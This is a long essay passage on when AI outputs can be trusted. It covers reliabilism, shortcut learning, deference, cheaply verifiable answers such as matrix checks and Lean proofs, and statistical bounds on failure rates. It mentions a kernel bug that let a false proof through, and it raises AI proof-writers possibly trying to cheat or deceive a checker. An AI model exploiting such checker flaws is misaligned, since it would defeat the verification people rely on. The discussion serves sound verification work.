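That verdict doesn't follow from reliability. Suppose a network could pick out convicted men by their faces, in fair samples from many countries and with almost no false alarms. Most of its outputs would be true, and a reliabilist who stopped there would have to say that we are justified in believing them, even if criminologists couldn't explain them. Durán avoids this result only by including the indicators in his definition, and their role is unclear. If they are requirements, a system that found something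 new could get no credit until accepted theory accommodated it. If they are evidence, background knowledge matters because it helps us judge whether a high score will last.

The second reading is more plausible, and it still counts heavily against the network. Wu and Zhang state that the criminals' photographs were government-issued, while most of the others came from the websites of organisations such as estate agents and law firms. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* argues that such differences between the two sets of images readily explain the high scores. Wu and Zhang cropped the pictures to the face and tried to rule out differences between cameras, but they could not control for the men's social class, and they expected the network to do worse if they could. They also conceded that treating a conviction as proof of criminality was a serious oversight. The network may therefore have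 learned to recognise poverty, a relaxed expression, or the kind of person courts convict.

Wu and Zhang thought their critics had ignored one of their checks. They retrained the programs on the photographs with random labels, and none did better than chance. This is good evidence that the original score did not come from overfitting, in which a program fits accidents of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. But it does not rule out a shortcut, because if the two groups of photographs differ in some irrelevant way, a program can use that difference when the labels follow the groups but not when the labels are random.

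Durán also compares the network to Ptolemy's model of the heavens, which predicted the planets' positions accurately but was wrong about how they move. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. An astronomer could reasonably use Ptolemy's model to predict where Mars would be next month, but she could not credit it with correctly explaining why Mars would be there. Similarly, even a reliable classifier would not establish Wu and Zhang's "law".

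Background knowledge is also harder to apply where a field has no settled view of what the machine is doing. Two of the original four sources, the history of implementations and expert judgment, depend on people in the field already knowing how to use such systems well. Grote and colleagues object that machine learning often disrupts the norms for using them. For example, judges disagree about how far to rely on algorithmic estimates of risk. Computational reliabilism may then presuppose the understanding of these systems that it was meant to provide.

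### Right for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, accepts that a reliable system can justify a belief but denies that this is enough for trust. He takes an example from DeGrave and colleagues, who studied networks that detect Covid-19 in chest x-rays. The x-rays of infected and healthy patients came from different collections, and the networks learned to use differences between the collections, such as the space above the patient's shoulders. Vandenburgh thinks that even if such a network were right most of the time, its users would have justified, true beliefs about their patients but would not know that the diagnoses were correct.

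He compares them to someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock when it happens to be 8:14. A closer comparison is a legal puzzle in which one company runs 80% of a city's buses and an unidentified bus causes a crash. Blaming that company would be right 80% of the time, but most people think a court needs evidence about this particular crash. Statistics can also make a useless test look reliable. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that never detects it gives the right answer for 98% of patients.

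Vandenburgh proposes that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been wrong. The belief must be true in every sufficiently similar possible situation in which the person would still hold it. Moving a patient a few centimetres changes almost every pixel of the image but leaves the situation similar, so the usual mathematical distance between two images is a poor measure of similarity here.

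Safety doesn't require a system to ignore everything irrelevant. Vandenburgh imagines a program that must report whether x is 0 or 1 and that also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 as well. It computes

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports that x is 1 if z is above 0.5. The irrelevant number changes z from 1 to 1.3 when x is 1, but it never changes the answer. Anyone who inspected the calculation would see the program using y and might reject it, although it cannot go wrong.

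A reliabilist can answer much of this objection. If reliability is a propensity across an appropriate range of cases, and that range includes patients who stand a little lower in the frame, the x-ray network isn't reliable. (How wide the range should be is disputed separately, and Buijsman favours a local range around the case at hand.) The bus case is harder to answer, because the 80% rule may hold across any range and still give us no information specific to this crash. But Vandenburgh's conclusion about trust also depends on the premise that we should stop inquiring, or act, only when we know. People often act reasonably without knowing, as when a farmer brings in the hay because of a 90% forecast of rain.

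Humphreys argues that egregious errors count against an algorithm's reliability however rarely they occur, an objection Durán (2025) tries to answer in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Two systems might each date 99% of an archive's photographs correctly, but one misses the rest by a year or two while the other assigns a picture of a jet airliner to 1850. A single success rate doesn't show this difference. Evaluators could report a separate rate for errors of each size, though they may need a great many trials to estimate how often rare errors occur.

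### The user and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt argue that we should ask whether a person forms beliefs reliably, rather than whether the machine is reliable, because the person's belief is what needs justifying. They describe a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this to mean the object is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. Although both see the same output, one may be forming beliefs reliably and the other not. The robot also maps radiation, but so far only from solid sources. A police officer who doesn't know this could believe a contaminated room is safe, even if the map has none of the errors its designers tested for.

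Durán now accepts that the relevant process is wider than the algorithm. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) goes further by proposing complementarity, the extra accuracy that a person and a system achieve together, as one more indicator of reliability. It also states the theory's conclusion more modestly, holding that reliability gives a person defeasible reasons (ones that later evidence can overturn) to use an output in deciding what to do.

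Schmidt and Blatt also complain that "most of the time" sets no threshold, and they think the threshold should rise with the stakes. They use a well-known example in which a man remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays and drives home without depositing a cheque. If a late deposit would cost him a small fine, we may say he knows that the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, we may want him to check the opening hours first. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes change what he knows or only what he ought to do. An evaluator can avoid taking sides by estimating the rate first and then asking whether it is high enough for the purpose. The stakes don't change the rate, but a rate of 97% may be too low when someone's life depends on it.

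Most users can't estimate how reliable a system is themselves. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes this point about people subject to automated decisions, since testing a model takes statistical and computational expertise. Schmidt and Blatt propose that independent bodies certify systems instead. They would require developers to give certifiers a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts, the design choices and the problems the developers foresee. This gives up some of the original aim of computational reliabilism, which was to do without information about the machine's inner workings.

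Other critics think we need to ask about more than reliability. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* suggests that people already treat machine learning much as a reliabilist would, but argues that some uses also need a moral justification, which has to come from robust human procedures around the system. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives the example of a weapon that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but takes no account of civilians nearby. This objection is compatible with reliabilism as an account of belief, but it means that being justified in believing an output is not enough to justify acting on it. Even a perfectly accurate face classifier would not settle whether the police may stop a man because of his face, and Wu and Zhang themselves opposed any practical use of theirs.

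### Deferring to a machine that is better than you

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) considers two views on whether a person's own judgment should still count when the system she uses is more reliable than she is. According to preemptionism, which Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, the user should replace her own reasons with the authority's verdict. The main argument for this view is that if the authority has a better track record than she does, mixing in her own opinion will tend to make her less accurate. According to the total evidence view, she should add the verdict to the reasons she already has and give it a great deal of weight.

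A calculation shows what is at issue. Suppose the archivist has to say whether photographs date from before or after a war. The system is right 95% of the time, she is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the system is right is

(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 89%

When they agree, the system has about a 98% chance of being right. So she should side with the system every time, as preemptionists say. But if she ignores her own opinion, she will put that chance at 95% for every photograph and lose a good way of choosing which ones to check. The advantage of keeping her opinion shrinks if their errors are not independent, for example because both rely on the hats.

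Lange favours the total evidence view. He worries that people will assume a successful system has already taken their reasons into account, and that experts who always defer will lose their skills. He names four conditions in which a user should withhold or revisit deference:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
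- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last condition would apply if the archivist recognised a building in the background and knew that work on it began in 1931. Otherwise, Lange says, the user should defer. So in ordinary cases his rule is closer to preemptionism than his talk of adding up reasons suggests. Lange thought in 2025 that few systems would easily qualify as authorities of this kind, and that narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation came closest.

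### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

We often accept a verdict from a doctor or a pottery expert who can't fully explain it. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that people who demand more transparency from algorithms than from people may be applying a double standard, because we overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge explains a sentence by citing her aims and beliefs, and we don't ask her to describe the brain activity behind it. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should be of a similar kind, and that rules requiring an account of a system's inner workings may ask too much.

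Günther and Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Peters (2023) adds a reason to doubt that the two are equally opaque. People who give reasons for their decisions often adjust their later behaviour to fit those reasons, so a stated reason helps predict what they will do next. Explanations generated for an algorithm's decisions have no such effect on the algorithm.

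We also have long experience of how people go wrong, but Lange notes that AI systems lack familiar signs of trouble such as hesitation. Their errors can be strange too. Vandenburgh mentions image classifiers that mistake dough for a jigsaw puzzle. And thousands of offices using one system may all make the same mistake, whereas thousands of clerks would make different ones.

A difference between people and machines justifies a different standard only if it is relevant to the standard's purpose. Vandenburgh doesn't require a classifier to withstand every deliberate attempt to fool it, because human perception couldn't do so either. Someone can paint a mule to look like a zebra, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that the animal they see is a zebra. Strange or repeated errors are mainly a reason to test machines more widely, which doesn't require transparency.

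Evaluators have to decide which tests to run, and they can miss important ones. The archivist would paint out the shelf-marks only if it occurred to her that the system might be reading them. She can make good guesses about what might mislead a human colleague, because much the same things would mislead her. It is harder for her to guess what might mislead a network, so even partial information about its method can help her decide where to look for errors.

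## When can an answer be checked without knowing how it was found?

The archivist has to guess what might mislead her system because she usually has no other way to tell whether a date is right. In some fields, an evaluator can easily check the answer itself, so it makes no difference whether the answer came from careful reasoning or a lucky guess.

Factoring is the standard example. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced that

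2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

According to E. T. Bell, who wrote popular histories of mathematics, Cole needed three years of Sundays to find these two factors. Anyone can multiply them with a pencil in a few minutes, get 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, and see that he was right. This check requires no opinion about Cole's method or record. Even a program that found correct factors only once in a thousand attempts would be useful, because its user could quickly discard the failures.

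Multiplying the two factors confirms only that they produce the original number, not that they are prime or that any explanation that came with them makes sense.

### Checking a matrix product with coin tosses

Suppose a program multiplies two matrices, A and B, which are square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns, and returns a third table, C, as their product. The usual way to work out one entry of the product is to multiply the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and add up the results. This takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries, or n³ altogether. Checking C by recomputing the product this way would therefore take a billion multiplications when n is 1,000.

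In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much quicker check:

1. Toss a coin n times to make a column r of n random entries, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two results differ, C is wrong. If they agree, start again with new coin tosses.

Multiplying a table by a single column takes n² multiplications, so a round takes about 3n². For n = 1,000, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

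A correct C passes every round, but a wrong C can pass by luck. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible columns r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
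| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

The check catches the error half the time, and it never does worse than this. To see why, let D be the table of errors, AB − C, and suppose its entry in row i and column j is some number d other than zero. Row i can pass only if that row of D, multiplied by r, gives zero. Toss the coins for every position except j first. The rest of the row then adds up to a fixed number e. If the last coin gives 0, the total is e, and if it gives 1, the total is e + d. These can't both be zero, so the last coin has at least an even chance of exposing the error. Each round uses new coins, so the chance that a wrong product survives twenty rounds is at most

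(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

which is less than one in a million.

This guarantee depends on the evaluator's coin tosses and requires no assumptions about the program. It holds even for a program designed to deceive, as long as the program must commit to C before the evaluator tosses the coins. If the program had r in advance, it could choose errors that cancel out.

The figure is the chance that a wrong product passes, which differs from the chance that a passing product is wrong. If only one in a thousand of the program's products is right, then up to about one in a thousand of those that pass twenty rounds may be wrong. Ten more rounds reduce that to about one in a million.

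Some methods multiply matrices faster than the usual one, but for large matrices no known method is as fast as the check, whose exponent is 2. According to Pagel (2026) in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had proved the lowest possible exponent for multiplication is 9/4. If the proof is correct, no multiplication method can be as fast as the check for large matrices.

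### Program checkers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised this approach in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker takes a program, an input and the program's output for that input, and it may also run the program on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker must accept the output with high probability. If the output is wrong, the checker must reject it with high probability. If the output is right but the program is wrong on other inputs, the checker may do either. Blum and Kannan also want a checker to do much less work than solving the problem would take, because a checker that solved the problem again would be slow and might contain the same mistake.

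One of their examples shows how to check an answer that comes with nothing to inspect. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. If a program reports that two graphs are isomorphic, it can be made to produce the relabelling, which is easy to check. If it reports that graphs G and H are not isomorphic, the checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and has the program determine whether the result is isomorphic to G. A correct program will answer yes whenever the checker picked G and no whenever it picked H. But if G and H are in fact isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks just like a shuffled copy of the other, so the program can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

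A checker of this kind justifies credit only for the answer it checked. It does not show whether the program will be right about the next pair of graphs, but we don't need to know that if we can run the checker again.

### What a proof assistant checks

A mathematical proof written out in enough detail can also be much easier to check than to find. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition that goes back to David Hilbert. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". A program can check such a list without understanding what the statements are about.

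Mathematicians rarely write proofs this way because it takes too long. When they do, they use programs called proof assistants, the most popular of which is Lean. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI systems can now write formal proofs. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced one of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Much more of mathematics can therefore be checked easily than a few years ago.

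Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the formal statement is correct, it matters in theory only that a proof exists, not what it contains. But an evaluator who accepts a theorem because Lean accepted it still has to trust the axioms, the formal statement, and the program that checks the proof.

Many kinds of programs can write Lean proofs, but a small program called the kernel has to check every one. A bug in the kernel can let a false theorem through. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple rule for generating whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. A separately written checker called nanoda also accepted the proof, because Kumar's copy of nanoda had a different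 bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, concludes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that independent checkers add little. He knows of no case of one catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two distinct bugs, so a second checker still helps if users keep it up to date.

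Lean now comes with a stronger safeguard, a new checker called con-leche. Claude wrote it under close human supervision and proved that it accepts only proofs that hold in a model built from ordinary set theory (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). This is slightly circular, since Lean's official kernel checked that proof. But a false theorem could get past both programs this way only if the official kernel had accepted a faulty proof about con-leche and the theorem exploited flaws in both. Bugs in the software that runs con-leche could also let a false theorem through, so Lean includes another version of the checker in a different programming language.

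Checking the axioms is simpler. A Lean user can declare any statement to be an axiom, including the theorem itself, and then "prove" the theorem in one line, but Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, names the three standard axioms that should appear, and any gap the author has left in the proof shows up as an extra entry. The same manual advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as if their author might be trying to cheat. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

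Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody will be able to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is worse. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

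A correct formal proof also does not show that the accompanying English argument is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. An AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is still proved if the formal statement expresses it correctly, but the formal proof gives the evaluator no reason to credit the written argument.

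### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result to depend on such checks is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The places where it equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all the remaining zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

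Working with Claude, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of the hypothesis, which he released on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, released with a four-page announcement but no readable version of the argument. It is correct.

The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. Several checkers, including Lean's kernel and con-leche, had accepted the proof. They ran on an export that contained no executable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with them.

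Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote Mathlib's statement for the occasion; *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described it. According to *The Twenty Lines*, Artificial Wasteland's clause-by-clause reading of the statement, its history shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. David Loeffler's first version of the statement did not exclude s = 1. If the assigned value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value is about −0.977, and the current statement excludes s = 1 anyway.

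Alpöge's release also proves a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions. It uses its own statements of that result, so readers have to examine them more carefully. Even so, a person needs to read only about twenty lines, and the library definitions they use, to know what the 17 million lines prove.

The checks were quick. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) records that con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds with 64 parallel processes and nanoda took about 28 minutes with 80. The checks need far more memory than most home computers have, but many university departments could repeat them.

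On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. At about 76,000 lines, it is less than 0.5% of the original length, so people have much less to read. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six checkers accepted it the next day.

### Truth and understanding

Pagel points out that no human has read the original proof. Some mathematicians and philosophers think this matters a great deal. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians want proofs to be intelligible and shareable. Someone who follows a proof learns the ideas that make the theorem true and can use them elsewhere. She can also believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle she can check every step herself.

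This objection is right about ideas, but that part of it concerns understanding, not truth. Pagel remarks that almost nobody doubted the Riemann hypothesis, which people had checked numerically for the first 12 trillion relevant zeros. Most mathematicians therefore hoped that a proof would explain why it is true. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that the hard part of one of his best results was finding the right concepts, after which the proof took a few pages. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide to the new proof with the help of AI systems. In the draft of 22 November, its central inequality depended on thirteen unproved hypotheses, although the Lean code proves the inequality in full.

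Knowing that a theorem is true is useful even if no one understands its proof. Mathematicians have spent a century proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". A correct proof of the hypothesis would let them drop the "if" from all of these results, even if no one had yet mastered the proof. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, says he would be glad if an AI system settled a question that had bothered him for years, but that the work wouldn't be finished until he understood the answer.

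The part about not taking anyone's word is harder to dismiss, and it predates modern AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries never match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and checked them with a computer. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that a mathematician can survey a traditional proof from start to finish. Nobody had surveyed this one, so he thought that accepting it changed what "proof" means and let a kind of experiment into mathematics. He imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, so brilliant that his colleagues began to accept results merely because he said he had verified them, and "Simon says" became a step in their proofs. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same form, although we have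 better evidence that computers are reliable.

Tymoczko is right that a computer check depends on a physical machine working properly, just as a person checking 200 pages by hand depends on her memory and attention. The Riemann proof passed several differently written checkers on machines in different places, so an undetected hardware fault is very unlikely to explain the result.

A priori knowledge does not rest on observation or experiment. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey argue that Appel and Haken gained such knowledge of their theorem because their program automated forms of reasoning that mathematicians already used. A language model's bare statement that a theorem is true can't provide it in the same way, because we don't know how the model arrived at the statement. But if we attach a proof checker that automates the way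 people check proofs, we can gain a priori knowledge from the model, even if the proof is too long for anyone to survey.

If Claude had announced that the Riemann hypothesis was true without giving a proof, mathematicians would have had to rely on its record, as the Martians relied on Simon's. With a formal proof, they have to trust only the checker, and its programmers know what each part is for. Duede can also consistently hold that the new proof gives mathematicians knowledge and complain that it doesn't give them what they most wanted.

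### Where cheap checking runs out

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that the same methods will make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Many of the answers people want from AI systems cannot be definitely tested.

Computer code is a borderline case. A programmer can run a function that calculates dates on 500 examples, find no mistake, and still not notice that it treats 2100 as a leap year. There are usually far too many possible inputs to test them all. A formal proof can cover every input, but it only shows that the program meets a specification, which someone has to get right. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Proofs about software also used to take a great deal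 of work. According to a review cited by Langley, the engineers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and writing it. AI can reduce that work, but users still have to decide what they want the program to do.

A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known, and even then one result may reveal little about how good the forecast was. If a system gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. A laboratory test can sometimes confirm a diagnosis easily, but in other cases the only decisive check is surgery. Sometimes the patient recovers after a treatment that would have helped with several illnesses, so the recovery doesn't show that the diagnosis was right. Open-ended advice is even harder to check. Someone who asks whether to change careers can follow only one path, and never finds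 out how the other would have gone.

Even in mathematics, an argument in ordinary language can be hard to check. Xena mentions that three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which came with Lean code, were retracted because of a sign error. Idrissi asks two or three other AI models to look for mistakes in a promising argument, but doesn't count their agreement as independent confirmation, because models tend to make the same errors.

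The archivist's newspaper provided an easy and conclusive check, but only for one photograph. Most of the others have no surviving caption, and researching a single street scene might take a week. She has time to do that for a sample of the collection, and will have to judge the remaining dates by how accurate the sampled ones prove to be.

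## How many successes are enough?

The archivist draws 50 photographs at random from the collection, researches each one, and finds that the system dated all 50 correctly. The other photographs come from the same boxes, so the sample is a fair guide to them, though not to aerial views or prints from another county. But 50 successes don't show that the system never fails, because a system that gets one date in fifty wrong has a 36% chance of dating all 50 correctly.

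### The rule of three

Suppose the system fails at some unknown rate p, and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of n correct answers in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The archivist can rule out any failure rate so high that her clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The highest rate she can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

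p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication use it for samples of more than 30 patients. In smaller samples, the rule slightly overstates the bound.

| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
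|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million | one in a million |

The bound rises to about 1.6% with one wrong date in 300, and to about 2.1% with two. Small samples also make it hard to tell whether one system is more reliable than another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots and other machines, warns that success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may differ only by chance.

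As with Freivalds's check, the 5% behind these bounds is the chance that a bad system passes. To estimate the chance that a system that passed is bad, the archivist also has to consider what she had reason to believe before the test.

### What the evaluator believed beforehand

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability distribution that represents those earlier beliefs, and updates it with the results. A common choice is the uniform prior, under which every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the failure rate is above x is then (1 − x)^(n+1). Setting this to 5% gives a bound of about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as before.

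The same prior gives the chance that the next m answers will all be correct:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 300 clean trials, the next answer has a 301/302 chance of being right. But the chance that the next 300 will all be right is 301/601, or about one half. A clean record therefore gives only even odds of another clean record of the same length.

The uniform prior is often unrealistic, because it gives a 50% probability to failure rates above one half. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. A doctor who expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95% sure its risk was below 0.75%, would have a bound of 0.11% after those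 167 patients.

The prior can matter more than the data. Even priors meant to represent ignorance disagree when there are no failures. Winkler and colleagues found that after ten clean trials, one family of such priors gives bounds on the failure rate anywhere from almost zero to 23.8%. An evaluator who doesn't trust any single prior can use the approach in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). The evaluator states only a few beliefs, updates every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favourable result.

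### When 300 successes are worth fewer

Imagine that 1,000 people answer ten yes/no questions by tossing coins. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1023/1024)^1000 ≈ 62%

Someone who meets only the winner sees a perfect record, but the winner's next answer still has only an even chance of being right. Developers can produce the same effect by training many versions of a system and publishing the test score of the best one. As Grote and colleagues explain, a test score is an unbiased estimate of future accuracy only if nobody used the test to choose the system, so a test set can provide such an estimate only once.

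The best remedy is to test the winning system on new questions. If there are none, the evaluator can demand a longer record. The chance that at least one of k systems, each with failure rate p, passes n trials is at most k(1 − p)^n. For 1,000 systems, keeping this chance below 5% raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 9.9/n, so it takes about 990 clean trials, not 300, to support a failure rate of at most 1%. But the evaluator has to know how many systems the developers tried, and the developers may not have kept count.

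A record is also weaker than it looks if its trials resemble one another. Suppose the archivist tests 300 photographs from 30 albums, ten from each. The pictures in an album often share a photographer, a camera and a year, so a system that dates one correctly will probably date the others correctly too. If the correlation between results within an album is 0.5, and different albums are independent, a standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent photographs that would be equally informative:

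300 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 55

The effective sample size would be 300 with no correlation and 30, one for each album, with perfect correlation. Using 55 in the rule of three raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to about 5.5%. This is only a rough guide, because the formula for effective sample size describes the uncertainty in an average, not the chance of a run with no errors. Correlation also reduces the effective sample size when test questions are reworded versions of one another or robot trials share an operator or set-up.

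The evaluator usually has to guess how correlated the runs are, and a record without failures gives little help in estimating this. Such a record, even a long one, could mean that the program rarely fails, or that its runs are so alike that the record amounts to a few successes repeated many times. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that under some prior beliefs about the correlation, further failure-free runs eventually lower the evaluator's confidence that the failure rate is below a given bound.

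Leaked answers can make a record worthless. Suppose the archive put 200 of the 300 photographs online with their dates in the captions, and the system's training data included those pages. The system may reproduce the captions. Only the other 100 photographs are then a fair test, and the bound rises to 3%. If the archivist doesn't know which photographs leaked, she can't make this correction. She needs photographs whose dates nobody had published when the developers collected the training data.

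### One failure in a billion

Some uses, such as flight control, require failure rates that no practical test could confirm. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center consider a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

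Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could find and fix bugs one by one and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs from a program reduced its failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The difficulty of testing a system depends partly on how often it has to act. A flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second, so it has a great many chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handled only one input a day and a tester could test each input in a tenth of a second, the test would take 1.32 years. They consider this optimistic, because systems that act less often usually take longer to process each input, and someone must also check whether each answer is correct.

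In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked whether other evidence could make up for the limits of testing. Suppose a team has built several successful products by the same process, and its new product also passes a long test without failing. Together, these facts should make us more confident in the new product than either would alone, but they think the gain would not be dramatic. A few past successes are weak evidence that a process is reliable, just as a few trials without failure are weak evidence about a program.

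Much stronger prior evidence would make a large difference. Suppose an evaluator has good grounds for assigning a 50% chance that a program is perfect, and otherwise holds the uniform prior. After 300 clean trials, the probability that it is perfect is 301/302, or 99.7%. A perfect program never fails, so the evaluator can be at least that confident that billions of future runs would all succeed. A mathematical proof might justify the 50% prior for a short program. The photograph system has no similar support, because some prints probably contain too little evidence for anyone to date them correctly.

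A proof that covers only part of a program can also reduce the number of runs needed. By the rule of three, it takes about three billion clean runs to support a failure rate of one in a billion. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) shows that if a proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur in use, three million runs on the remaining inputs are enough. If it covers all but a millionth, 3,000 are enough. This requires a program that the proof tool can analyse and an accurate estimate of how often each input occurs. Their tool handles programs that do fairly simple arithmetic on whole numbers, and such programs are far easier to reason about than a large neural network.

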